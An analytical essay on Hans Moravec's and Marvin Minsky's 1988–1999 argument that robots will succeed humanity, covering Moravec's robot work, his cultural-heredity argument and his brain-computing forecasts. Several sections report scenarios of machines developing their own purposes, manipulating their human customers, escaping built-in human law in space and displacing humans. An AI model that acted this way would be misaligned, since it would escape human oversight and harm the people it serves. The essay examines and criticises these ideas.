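# The roboticists' case that robots are humanity's heirs, 1988 to 1999

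## Who said that robots would inherit the Earth?

Machine succession is the replacement of biological humans by intelligent machines as the leading form of life. Between 1988 and 1999, two researchers who had built robots, Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that it was coming and that people had good reason to accept it. They claimed that machines would equal people in perceiving, moving and reasoning, and would then outgrow and replace biological humans. They also argued that people should think of those machines as their children, because the machines would take their skills, goals and values from human culture. Moravec, who expected machines to match people by about 2040, called them "mind children", and Minsky borrowed the phrase.

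### The two men

Moravec was born in Austria in 1948 and grew up in Montreal. In *Hans P. Moravec*, the curriculum vitae on his university web page, he dates his interest in thinking machines to childhood, when at ten he built a robot out of tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. He was at Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory from 1971 to 1980 and earned his doctorate there with a robot that steered by television camera. In 1980 he moved to Carnegie Mellon, where he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid to sell the kind of self-driving industrial vehicle that his laboratory had worked towards for two decades.

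Minsky (1927–2016) was a generation older and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In 1951 he built the first neural network simulator, a machine that imitated a web of nerve cells. According to MIT News' *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88* (2016), he joined MIT in 1958, co-founded its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1959 and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1969. His "Minsky Arm" of the late 1960s and early 1970s used a camera and a computer to build with toy blocks. MIT Media Lab's *Marvin Minsky, father of artificial intelligence, dies at 88* (2016) traces his later work on the human mind partly to that project.

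In 1985 Minsky edited a book, *Robotics*, that included a chapter by Moravec, and in 1993 both men sat on a World Economic Forum panel titled "Why Aren't Computers Useful, Yet".

### The texts

Six texts carry the argument, and Moravec wrote five of them.

- *Analog*, a science fiction magazine, bought Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), which put computers at up to a million times too slow to match human senses and predicted that a descendant of human culture, but not of human genes, would inherit the universe.
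- Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, expanded the article into a book for Harvard University Press, with a more careful estimate of the computing power that humanlike performance would take.
- Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, condensed the case into an essay about a mass-produced, general-purpose robot that would run different programs for different physical jobs, as a personal computer does for data.
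- Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, nearly doubled the length of that essay and added the economics, laws and space settlements of a world in which robots do the work.
- Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, endorsed Moravec's way of looking at the machines in the October issue of *Scientific American*, in an essay mainly about replacing human bodies and brains.
- *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, Moravec's second book, set out four generations of universal robot, one per decade, as Moravec (1998), in *Preface*, explains at its opening.

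Some of these dates vary between bibliographies. Moravec drafted the *Analog* article in July 1976 and sold it in 1978, and the magazine printed it in February 1979. *Robot* is usually dated 1999, though Moravec's own list has it published in November 1998. *The Age of Robots* also served as the keynote speech at the Extropy Institute's first conference, in spring 1994. The institute's members were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits.

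The texts also overlap a good deal. Whole paragraphs of the 1991 essay reappear almost unchanged in 1993, and the 1991 essay appeared in several places, including *Analog*, a NASA conference volume and the house magazine of Siemens. The long list of publications is therefore a sign of how widely Moravec spread the case rather than a series of independent arguments for it.

### Five hours to cross a room

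The case began with disappointing results in robotics. In Moravec's account, computer programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers by 1965. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and mechanical arms to their computers so that programs could collect information directly from the world. Programs for pure reasoning performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. They often failed completely, doing much worse than a six-month-old child.

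The gap had not closed by 1991. By then Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

Moravec had struggled with this gap for most of the 1970s. His robot, the Stanford Cart, was the size of a card table. Mechanical engineers at Stanford had built it in the early 1960s, under a NASA contract, to study how someone on Earth might drive a rover on the Moon. Moravec wanted it to drive itself. The cart carried a television camera and sent its pictures by radio to a large computer, which ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS, the unit he later used in his forecasts).

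The cart moved in lurches of about a metre, and each metre took ten to fifteen minutes. Before each lurch, it took pictures from several positions of a sliding camera. The program compared the pictures to work out the positions of about 100 visually distinctive features, according to Moravec's slide *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*, and used these to estimate how far the cart had travelled. It then planned a path around the obstacles and rolled the cart forward.

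*Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover*, Moravec's 1980 doctoral thesis, reports that the cart completed several 20-metre indoor courses. Each took about five hours and involved three or four swerves around obstacles. The cart did worse outdoors, where bright surfaces next to dark shadows gave poor pictures and the shadows moved while the computer was still working. It got past two obstacles there and ran into a third.

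A better-known figure comes from *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 interview with Moravec for *Wired*. Moravec said that his 1979 robot reached its destination three times out of four but took five hours to travel 90 feet. The thesis gives 20 metres, or about 66 feet, and is the better source because it was written at the time. On either figure, the cart covered between four and six metres an hour.

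Moravec accounts for the cart's hours of computing in the preface to *Robot*. Each picture had a million points. The computer took seconds to go through every point once, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to fully match the views from two eyes. Human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. John McCarthy, who had founded the Stanford laboratory and was one of Moravec's thesis advisers, believed that existing computers lacked only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Moravec's work on the cart convinced him that they were far too weak, whatever the program.

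### Why seeing is harder than chess

Moravec concluded from this that, in absolute terms, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting. This is counterintuitive because nearly everyone can cross a cluttered room without thinking, while very few people can play chess like a grandmaster.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, humans and their ancestors depended on seeing and moving to survive, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for these tasks. People overlook these skills because everyone has them, as do most animals. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the parts of the brain that handle it are poorly organised for the job. On this view, humans are bad at abstract reasoning but failed to notice because they had no competition until the computer. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (1999), an article for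 *Scientific American*, makes the same point in computing terms, arguing that the brain as a whole is not a general-purpose computer and that evolution shaped it for tasks such as finding food and escaping predators.

Arithmetic is Moravec's extreme case of machines outperforming people. William Shanks made the longest calculation of pi by hand. He reached 707 digits in 1873 after several years, but a mistake spoiled every digit after the 527th. In 1989 a program for testing a new computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. In 1991 Moravec rated the average computer a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

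The evolutionary half of the argument seems to me like something one could have said after almost any result. Moravec himself called the finding "not hard to rationalize" in evolutionary terms.

A long period of natural selection would explain why people are good at seeing, but it would not show that seeing takes an enormous amount of computation. The evidence for that second claim is the failure of machines and Moravec's comparison of the human retina with computer vision programs.

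"Reasoning" also has a narrow meaning here. The programs that kept pace with freshmen had no common sense and worked on small amounts of clear, correct information that people had prepared for them. Moravec's example is a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. As early as the *Analog* article, he had listed common-sense reasoning with seeing and hearing as the hardest things to automate. The contrast he found is between tidy formal problems and everyday ones, and much of what people call thinking deals with everyday problems.

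### Bottom-up and top-down

Moravec started with perception, which makes sense if perception is the hard part. Bottom-up research like his begins with sensing and movement and works up to reasoning, while top-down research begins with explicit reasoning, such as logic and planning, and leaves the senses for later. Conventional artificial intelligence at the time was top-down. The staff of Cyc, one of its largest projects, in Austin, Texas, set out to write down common sense as sentences of logic and expected to need more than one hundred million of them.

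Moravec wanted robot builders to imitate the evolution of animal minds by adding a few abilities at a time, so that successive machines would behave like animals with more and more complex nervous systems. Builders could look to biology for solutions, as students look to the answers at the back of a textbook. In *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover*, first published in 1983, Moravec (1990) called this step-by-step work on a mobile machine one of the best ways to reach general artificial intelligence. He described the parallel with evolution as loose, and it does not oblige engineers to follow nature's order. The parallel gave him a sequence of things to build, and later a timetable.

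Researchers who agreed on starting from the bottom still disagreed about what to build there. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks of MIT gave up on robots that model their surroundings. He instead connected sensors to motors through networks of simple programs, each for one behaviour, such as avoiding an obstacle. In his *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article *robotics*, Moravec (2003) found the resulting insectlike machines engaging. But he thought their behaviour was too erratic for large robots, and he saw no direct way to make them carry out the long sequences of actions that useful work requires.

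The first robots at Moravec's own laboratory after the cart were about ten times faster and ten times more accurate than it was, but they still failed suddenly, for instance by misidentifying an object and driving into a wall. In 1984 Moravec replaced the expensive cameras with ten-dollar sonar range finders and had the program map the space around the robot, instead of tracking only separate objects as the older programs had. He told Platt that, to his surprise, the new robot navigated reliably and fairly quickly.

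Moravec also wanted to keep top-down work on reasoning programs. These programs could not use camera data, which was too plentiful and too noisy. But a robot with a good world model (an internal simulation of its surroundings) would already hold the neat descriptions they need, such as "the knife is on the countertop" or "the robot is holding a cup." Moravec expected engineers to combine the two lines of research at that point and produce a robot with the general competence of a human being.

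### A successor, or humanity transformed

In the abstract of *The Universal Robot*, Moravec wrote that humanity will by then have produced "a worthy successor" or, "depending on your point of view", shaken off some of its inherited limitations and turned itself into something quite new. The 1993 essay keeps both descriptions but makes the second grander, with humanity having "transcended" its inherited limitations.

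The choice matters because in the first description humanity ends and something else carries on, while in the second humanity continues in a different form. Moravec's writings support both. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, opens with a passage from *Mind Children* in which the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny". But from the *Analog* article onward, Moravec also described an operation that would let individual people join the machines, in which a surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain, piece by piece, with a computer simulation. Minsky thought it made little sense to divide the future into "us" and "them".

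The claim that robots will inherit the Earth, in those words, comes from the title and last paragraph of Minsky's essay. At least once, in 1991, Moravec instead left the Earth to "meek humans", as a nature preserve supported by industry in space, while the machines spread through the rest of the universe.

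## Why call robots our heirs and not our rivals?

Moravec's answer was that human beings have two inheritances, and that intelligent machines will carry on the larger one. Moravec fitted the argument into one paragraph near the end of *The Universal Robot*, having already worked through much of it in the prologue of *Mind Children*. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Humans have two forms of heredity. One is biological and travels on strands of DNA. The other is cultural and passes from mind to mind by example, language, books and, recently, machines.
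2. Culture already holds far more information than the genes do, and it changes much faster.
3. Culture is gradually taking over jobs that biology used to do, and more and more of what people need happens outside human bodies, in tools and machines.
4. A fully intelligent robot would let culture continue by itself, without human biology.
5. Such robots learn human skills, share human goals and take their shape from human values, so people can view them as their children, "the children of our minds".

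The first four steps are about where information goes. The fifth is about family, and it is the only one that gives anyone a reason to be glad.

### Two kinds of heredity

The biologist Richard Dawkins had already taken the first step in "Memes", a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He likened cultural transmission to genetic transmission because both mostly preserve what came before but can still evolve. His example was language. Parents have passed English to their children without a break since Chaucer's time, yet Chaucer could not have held a conversation with a modern English speaker.

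In the prologue, Moravec calls people "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture", and says many of their biological traits no longer suit what their minds have invented. He adds that when a person dies, their genes usually live on in relatives, but much of what they learned the hard way is lost. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, compared the passage to Dr Jekyll's wish to house his two natures separately. The comparison is apt because step 4 proposes separating the biological and cultural halves.

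Step 2 makes one claim about quantity and one about speed. On quantity, Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, put human DNA at about a billion bits, which evolution took at least three billion years to produce. A billion bits is roughly the text of two hundred novels, so any town library holds more. The comparison also holds for a single person. Moravec (1995), in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, estimated that a million billion bits would be more than enough to encode a human brain. That is up to a million times the figure for DNA, though it includes everything private to the person as well as culture. But the number of bits is a poor guide to their importance, since no one could read the novels without the brain that DNA builds.

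Moravec described a history in which change sped up in stages. Evolution by blind trial produced nervous systems that could learn, and learning does not need a new body for each experiment. Animals then began to pass on discoveries by example, and humans by language. Foresight let people test an action before taking it. Information machinery sped up change again, until technical societies were rediscovering in years what had taken biological evolution millions of years. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1*, Moravec (1998) set pictures of an African village and a stone axe beside Manhattan and a microchip, and wrote that this change came "much too fast for our biology to have kept up".

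Recent work supports step 2. Genetic Literacy Project's *Genes take a back seat as culture drives human evolution forward* (2025) reports that Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argued in the journal *BioScience* that culture is overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution because it solves problems much faster. Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution* quotes Wood as saying, "It's not even close." But people still carry the culture they have in mind, such as farming methods and legal codes, so their argument has little bearing on whether culture could manage without human bodies.

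Step 3 also looks right as a description. Human minds evolved to hold the skills and memories of Stone Age life, and Moravec listed the ways people have since coped with far more: division of labour, poetry and schooling as aids to memory, written records, and lately machines that do some of the thinking unaided. In each case, though, the work moved out of the body while the purpose still came from people, as it does when they use a clock or a library. Something more has to happen before culture can exist without them.

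### A second genetic takeover

For step 4 Moravec borrowed the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's theory that the first organisms were clay crystals. A clay crystal has flaws, and if it grows and then breaks, the pieces may carry the same flaws into the next round of growth. Crystals whose flaws helped them spread would become more common. On this theory, some of them began to use organic molecules, perhaps to stabilise the clay, and so had two hereditary materials at once. *The Origin of Life*, a page on Tim Tyler's website about the theory, describes this as characteristic of a "genetic takeover". Eventually the organic molecules could copy themselves without help, and the clay disappeared from the organisms.

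Moravec thought that culture was taking over from DNA, as organic molecules had once taken over from clay in Cairns-Smith's theory. Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of passages about the theory, traces Moravec's use of it to a 1987 talk at the first conference on artificial life. The talk became a 34-page chapter, *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (Moravec, 1989). In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that once machines can handle their own maintenance, reproduction and self-improvement, "the new genetic takeover will be complete".

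The clay theory is weak. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, in a passage that Tyler reproduces, rejected it because nobody had convincingly shown heredity in clay, or shown that clay could become complex enough to produce RNA. The physicist Paul Davies also saw very little experimental evidence for it, but thought the principle of a takeover was sound regardless of the first material. Moravec probably needs only that principle, since step 4 requires only that a second system of heredity could outlast the first. Clay is an illustration of how that could happen.

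A more interesting objection is that culture can never stray far from what suits human genes, because if a custom leaves people with fewer descendants, natural selection will favour people whose genes make them warier about what they copy. But this limit applies only while culture depends on human brains, since selection among human genes doesn't affect robots. So if engineers can build the robot that Moravec described, step 4 holds.

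The trouble is that a takeover implies displacement. If DNA did seize its place from some earlier replicator, Dawkins wrote, the originals were "utterly destroyed", leaving no trace in modern organisms. Dawkins did use family words for such a takeover. In a passage of *The Blind Watchmaker* that Tyler also reproduces, he suggested that a new replicator might leave "its parent DNA" far behind, along with its grandparent clay if Cairns-Smith was right. But "parent" there means only the previous replicator, and being a parent doesn't save it from being left behind. In his own prologue, Moravec described DNA as "out of a job" after losing an evolutionary race. The New Atlantis pairs Moravec with a passage from Gregory Paul and Earl Cox's *Beyond Humanity*, in which "a better and more competitive organism" crowds people out of their niche on Earth, though this is supposedly not the end of humanity.

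On both accounts the machines are rivals to human biology and heirs to something else. Whether they are *our* heirs depends on whether "us" means our biology or our culture. Moravec chose culture, mainly because it is bigger and faster. But a person who gets hungry, fears death and wants grandchildren is more than a carrier of culture, and stands to lose something in the contest as well as to win.

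### What a library keeps

In 1991 Moravec wrote that the losing half, our biological heritage, would be "safely stored in libraries at least", though with its importance "greatly diminished". *Mind Children* applies the same idea to other species. In a passage that Leithauser quotes at length, computers take over the thoughts and skills of large-brained animals such as dolphins and elephants, while the simplest organisms might contribute little more than the information in their DNA. Moravec argued that this knowledge may be safer in data banks spread through the universe than on one small planet, where genes and ideas often disappear along with the conditions that produced them.

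This is reasonable as a point about storage but much weaker as a claim about survival, because the dodo is still extinct even if a museum holds its complete DNA.

Moravec's view of the mind doesn't support the claim either. He believed that a person is a pattern that different hardware can run. On that view, a stored human could live again. But in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* he also observed that a thousand years on a passive storage medium would seem to a mind like no time at all. The file therefore offers at best a chance of living again, because a machine would have to run it, and whether one does depends on the machines' interest in human beings. The nature preserve on Earth that Moravec had in mind for living humans, paid for by industry in space, depends on the machines in the same way.

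The record might also have many gaps. The blog post *Large swarms of stupid minions* (2014) warned that takeovers by machine intelligence probably cause mass extinctions and destroy much useful inherited information. Its author, who took up the study of cultural evolution to help people through the change to an economy run by machine intelligence, thought a rapid transition would make things worse, and Moravec expected a very rapid one.

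### Is a pupil a child?

Step 5 contains a claim about kinship and a claim about values. The review *Moravec's Mind Age* spells out the claim about kinship. Our children are creations of our bodies, and robots would be creations of our minds. Since our minds are what make us most distinctively human, robots would be our children in the more important sense.

Moravec is right that kinship does not require shared DNA. An adopted child gets culture from its parents but none of their genes, and is entirely their child. But passing on information is not enough to make someone a parent, since a schoolteacher may pass on more knowledge than either parent does. Adoptive parents also commit themselves to a particular child, the child becomes attached to them, and they have obligations to each other for the rest of their lives.

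Anyone can also pick up a culture, including a rival. Rome learned much of its philosophy and sculpture from Greece, which it ruled. A company that copies a competitor's methods has inherited the competitor's culture in Moravec's sense, and may well use it to put the competitor out of business. Descent through culture therefore doesn't settle whether robots would be our heirs or our conquerors.

Moravec did not consistently treat the machines as children. In the prologue they are newborns that need "parental care". In the essays of 1991 and 1993 the first universal robots are "literal-minded slaves", and in the later essay Moravec saw little reason for qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers can build a robot to enjoy it. Later in the same essay, robot companies have studied their human customers so closely that they steer them with small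 cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers", which reverses the roles of parent and child. We would worry about parents who thought of their children as slaves, so Moravec's relative ease about robot bondage is some evidence that he did not mean "children" entirely seriously.

### Learning from us and wanting what we want

The 1991 paragraph makes three claims about the machines' upbringing. The first, that robots learn our skills, is close to certain, since initially there is nobody else to learn from. The second, that our values shape them, is nearly automatic, because people's values shape everything they build, including slot machines and landmines. The third, that robots share our goals, is harder to satisfy, and it is the claim that would make them good heirs. Moravec (1998) strengthened it in *Robot*, describing machines that "share our goals and values".

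Suppose machines had learned everything humans know but cared about nothing that humans care about. Steps 1 to 4 would all hold. Culture would still be the larger inheritance, it would still have moved into machines, and it would carry on without us. Yet hardly anyone would call this a happy succession. A catalogue description of *Robot* moves directly from the premise that the machines are our children to the conclusion that we will want them to outdistance us, and only the word "children" makes that inference persuasive.

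The case for calling robots our heirs relies heavily on their inheriting our goals, but the support for this is thin. In the 1995 *Wired* interview, Moravec told Platt that robots will learn everything they know from us, and that "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours". Platt supplied the reasoning by analogy, arguing that future machines will develop from our initial programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA, and so should keep many of our priorities. This conflates learning skills with acquiring desires, which Moravec's designs keep separate. In the robot minds he proposed, powerful modules do the planning, while much simpler conditioning modules determine which outcomes are desirable by giving rewards and penalties. A robot built this way could learn every human skill without its desires changing. Somebody has to install the desires separately, and Moravec himself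 warned that the many programs in a conditioning suite would interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately".

Learning a skill can require finding out what people want, as learning to cook well requires finding out what they enjoy eating. But finding out what people want is not the same as wanting it for them, as the companies with their toddlers show, so a robot could learn our skills without sharing our values. On the first page of *The Universal Robot*, Moravec also predicted that robots making more and more decisions alone would "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own", and it is hard to see why those purposes would be the same as ours.

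### How morals would evolve in space

The best evidence against step 5 is Moravec's own account of what the machines become. In *The Age of Robots*, automated companies on Earth have human law built into their software, but a parent firm can fail and leave a research division stranded in space. Moravec used the word "Ex" both for such a division and for a human being who has given up legal humanity, left Earth and become a machine. Far from people and taxes, a stranded division seldom meets a situation to which its built-in laws apply. It also keeps altering itself without human voters to direct the changes, and the laws have less and less effect on what it does. Former humans are under no compulsory law from the start. Moravec described an abandoned division to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

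Moravec supposed that an Ex, which constantly redesigns itself and so needs something stable, might divide its mind into a detailed design that changes often and a "constitution" of general principles that it deliberately leaves unquestioned and hardly ever alters. Occasionally an Ex changes its constitution slightly after an accident or a long study, or adopts part of another's. Exes with more effective constitutions slowly become more numerous, and those with very bad ones die out. Moravec concluded that constitutions would be "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world".

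If Darwinian selection still applies to Exes, the morals that last will be those that help an Ex survive. Exes would start with human values, but nothing would stop those values from changing. In *After Life*, Moravec had expected culture to "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots". By 1993 he thought Darwinian selection would "remain the final arbiter", because even a superintelligence foresees the future only dimly, especially where it involves things more complex than itself. The later view is more careful, but it weakens the inheritance argument, because only machines that had escaped selection could keep human values simply by deciding to. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, repeated the passage about fading laws and evolving constitutions almost word for word, although the title suggests that the human inheritance would last.

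Moravec saw reason for optimism because Exes would benefit from behaving decently. A human can keep up personal relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex would have a lasting memory of billions. A cheat could therefore never escape its record, and trustworthy Exes would find it far easier to strike deals. Moravec also expected former humans to stay humanly decent, asking why anyone would choose to become a psychopath.

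The argument about reputation is reasonable but limited. It gives an Ex reason to be honest with those whose cooperation it may need, but not with anyone who has nothing to trade. In the same essay, Moravec wrote that an entity that falls behind its neighbours will probably be eaten, and that this might be the routine fate of humans who stay too long on slow Earth before leaving. So even if Exes treat one another decently, they would not reliably do the same for their human parents.

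*Bodies, Robots, Minds* describes the end of this process, when the descendants of the Exes are "unhuman superminds" whose affairs are as far from human concerns as ours are from those of bacteria. To compete among them, a human mind would have to replace its parts one after another until it too had become an AI. Even so, Moravec still called these minds "our ethereal grandchildren".

### Children grow away from their parents too

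Human children also depart from their parents' values without ceasing to be their children. This is the best reply available to Moravec, and he came close to making it when he told Platt that robots will no more mean our extinction than "a new generation of children spells the extinction of the previous generation of adults". Much of what we believe about religion, marriage and government would have appalled Chaucer's contemporaries, but we are still their descendants. So the fact that machine constitutions would change does not by itself refute the claim that robots are our descendants.

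The reply has difficulty with how far the change can go. Human generations differ, but each child is born with much the same hungers, fears and attachments as its parents, whatever they teach it, because those come with the genes. Moravec relied on this when he defended the bondage of robots. He wrote that overriding a human being's inherited motives takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance, while a robot has only the motives its builders gave it. At first this might even favour the machines, since careful builders could in principle make a robot kinder than any child. Later it counts against them, because once they rewrite themselves, no inherited motives limit how far they can change. Step 4 leaves behind the genetic half of our inheritance, which has kept human children recognisable to their parents.

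The comparison with a new generation also treats the death of individuals and the end of the human line as the same thing. Children outlive adults who were going to die anyway, and then have human children of their own. People fear that machine succession would end this line, or let it continue only if the machines allow it.

The reply works about as well for robots as for human children, as long as people design and train the robots and live among them. Moravec expected robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040, and put the Exes' independent evolution at 2100 and beyond. Given those dates, the comparison with ordinary parenthood would be fair for some sixty or seventy years, and after that the machines would be raising one another.

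## How did Moravec calculate when machines would match the brain?

Moravec based his date for robots that reason like people, 2030 to 2040, on a simple calculation. He estimated how much computing the human brain does, then how long the computer industry would take to sell that much computing at an ordinary price. He expected machines to match people in perceiving, moving and reasoning, which he called human equivalence, at about the time this hardware went on sale, because he thought programs would improve as fast as researchers got better machines.

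### From the eye to the brain

The calculation starts with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and engineers had written programs that do some of the same work, so it gave Moravec a rate of exchange between nerve tissue and computing. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the figures:

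- The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
- It processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection.

Ten million detections a second, at 100 instructions each, come to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. In 1991, that speed required a Cray 2, one of the world's leading supercomputers.

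Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. In 1991 he multiplied his estimate for the retina by ten thousand and got ten trillion operations a second (10 million MIPS). By 1998 he was multiplying by a hundred thousand, which gave 100 million MIPS. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had first scaled by the number of neurons and later by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But the 1998 paper gives the brain 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, a ratio of only one thousand, so the 1991 multiplier must have included something besides neuron count.

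Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS is for efficient programs that do the brain's job, but simulating the brain cell by cell would take more computing power. The estimate works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. Moravec admitted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He had in mind programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together.

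Moravec offered two fairly weak checks on the 1998 figure. One uses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs use about 16,000 instructions per position, so its chess was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS of computing, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent way to measure that fraction. The 1991 estimate would have made it about a third, which could also have seemed plausible.

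The other check uses memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so this agrees with the estimate of 100 million MIPS. But the one byte is a guess, and the ratio mostly reflects what computer buyers find convenient.

Moravec's 1993 essay *The Age of Robots* repeats his estimate of 10 million MIPS for a brain but gives its "human-class" robots of 2030 to 2040 only 3 million. He argued elsewhere that useful robots can manage with less computing power than a full brain, which may explain the difference, but the lower figure may also be a slip. In the essay, computing power rises about thirtyfold from each generation of robots to the next, except at the last step, where it rises threefold. Another thirtyfold step would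 have given 30 million MIPS, three times the brain estimate.

### A thousandfold every twenty years

The 1991 essay has machine calculation improving a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, which is the same as doubling every two years. At that rate, the waiting time is

years = 20 × log₁₀(power needed ÷ power available) ÷ 3

The average desktop machine of 1991 performed about a million operations a second. The brain estimate was ten trillion, which is ten million (10^7) times as many. If computing power grows a thousandfold (10^3) every 20 years, closing that gap takes 20 × 7 ÷ 3, or about 47 years from 1991, which gives 2038. Moravec wrote "less than fifty years".

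In the formula, an error in the estimate of the brain's power has little effect on the date. If the estimate is ten times too low, machines match the brain about seven years later. With the 1998 figure of 100 million MIPS, the formula gives 2044. The growth rate affects the date more, since halving it would double the wait.

For the 1998 paper, Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. Computing power per dollar doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Moravec concluded from this that a $1,000 machine would match the brain before 2030. That was cautious given his latest figure of 500 MIPS for the power available to individual AI programs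 in 1998. From there, power would reach 100 million MIPS by about 2016 if it doubled every year, or by about 2024 if it doubled every 18 months.

Moravec expected the growth in computing power to continue, though many engineers thought it would stop. He pointed out that in the mid-1970s experts had given detailed reasons why chip features could not shrink much below 3 micrometres. Progress then sped up, because companies with enough money at stake put into production solutions that research laboratories had already developed. He expected the similar warnings of 1996 to prove wrong too.

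Yearly doubling did not last in ordinary processors. In 1999, an Apple laptop costing $1,600 ran at a little over 500 MIPS. By the 2008 update of *Rise of the Robots*, an Apple laptop costing $1,099 ran at about 10,000. Performance per dollar had therefore doubled roughly every 22 months, close to the older rate. The update put the remaining wait at 20 or 30 years.

### How the forecast moved

The first version of the forecast was far more optimistic. For the *Analog* article, Moravec compared the brain with the PDP-10, the computer that most AI laboratories then used, and calculated in two ways that the brain was about a million times more powerful. He first estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations a second to million-point images, while a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation. This made the machine 1.6 million times too slow, but he divided that figure by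 ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. For the second calculation, he assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, and compared the total with the rate at which a PDP-10 can change its state.

A small computer slightly weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in 1978, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. Moravec expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, which would reduce the total to a million dollars by about 1988. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) calls the article a polemic for a crash program and lists how he revised it.

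| Forecast | Power needed | Price of the machine | Expected by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analog* article, 1978 | 1 million MIPS | $1 million | 1988 |
| Later updates of the article | 1 million MIPS | several million dollars | 2000 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 million MIPS | $10,000 | 2028 |
| *Robot*, 1998 | 100 million MIPS | $1,000 | 2038 |
| Journal paper, 1998 | 100 million MIPS | $1,000 | before 2030 |

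Moravec's predicted date moved from 1988 to 2028 more because of money than because of his estimate of the brain's computing power. He had hoped that someone would fund AI on the scale of the Apollo program, or at least of a nuclear weapons laboratory, but by the mid-1980s he had given up on that. Nobody, he argued, would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available cheaply. So he began to ask when a machine "brain" would cost less than a human worker, and settled on a price of about $1,000.

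How steady Moravec's forecast looks after 1988 depends on the text. The prefaces put human equivalence forty years away in both 1988 and 1998, so the predicted date became ten years later. Forecasts that never come true recede in this way, but over that decade Moravec also made the target a hundred times harder by asking for ten times the power at a tenth of the price. At the growth rate in the 1991 essay, meeting the harder target would take 13 more years, three more than he added. The journal paper, from the same year as *Robot*, left the date unchanged.

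### Can the retina stand for the whole brain?

The step from retina to brain is the weakest part of the calculation. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, calls it a "risky extrapolation" that has to serve until something better turns up. It assumes that a gram of brain does about as much useful computing as a gram of retina. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he defended this assumption by observing that the brain's other neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system.

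The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg questioned the assumption in comments published with the 1998 paper. The retina is flat, repetitive and highly optimised, while the brain's cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. Sandberg also preferred to scale by number of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small, but scaling by neurons would lower it, because the brain becomes a smaller multiple of the retina. His separate estimate does support a higher figure. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of neurons, each connected to 1% of the others and sending 100 signals a second along each connection. At one instruction per signal, that comes to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's number.

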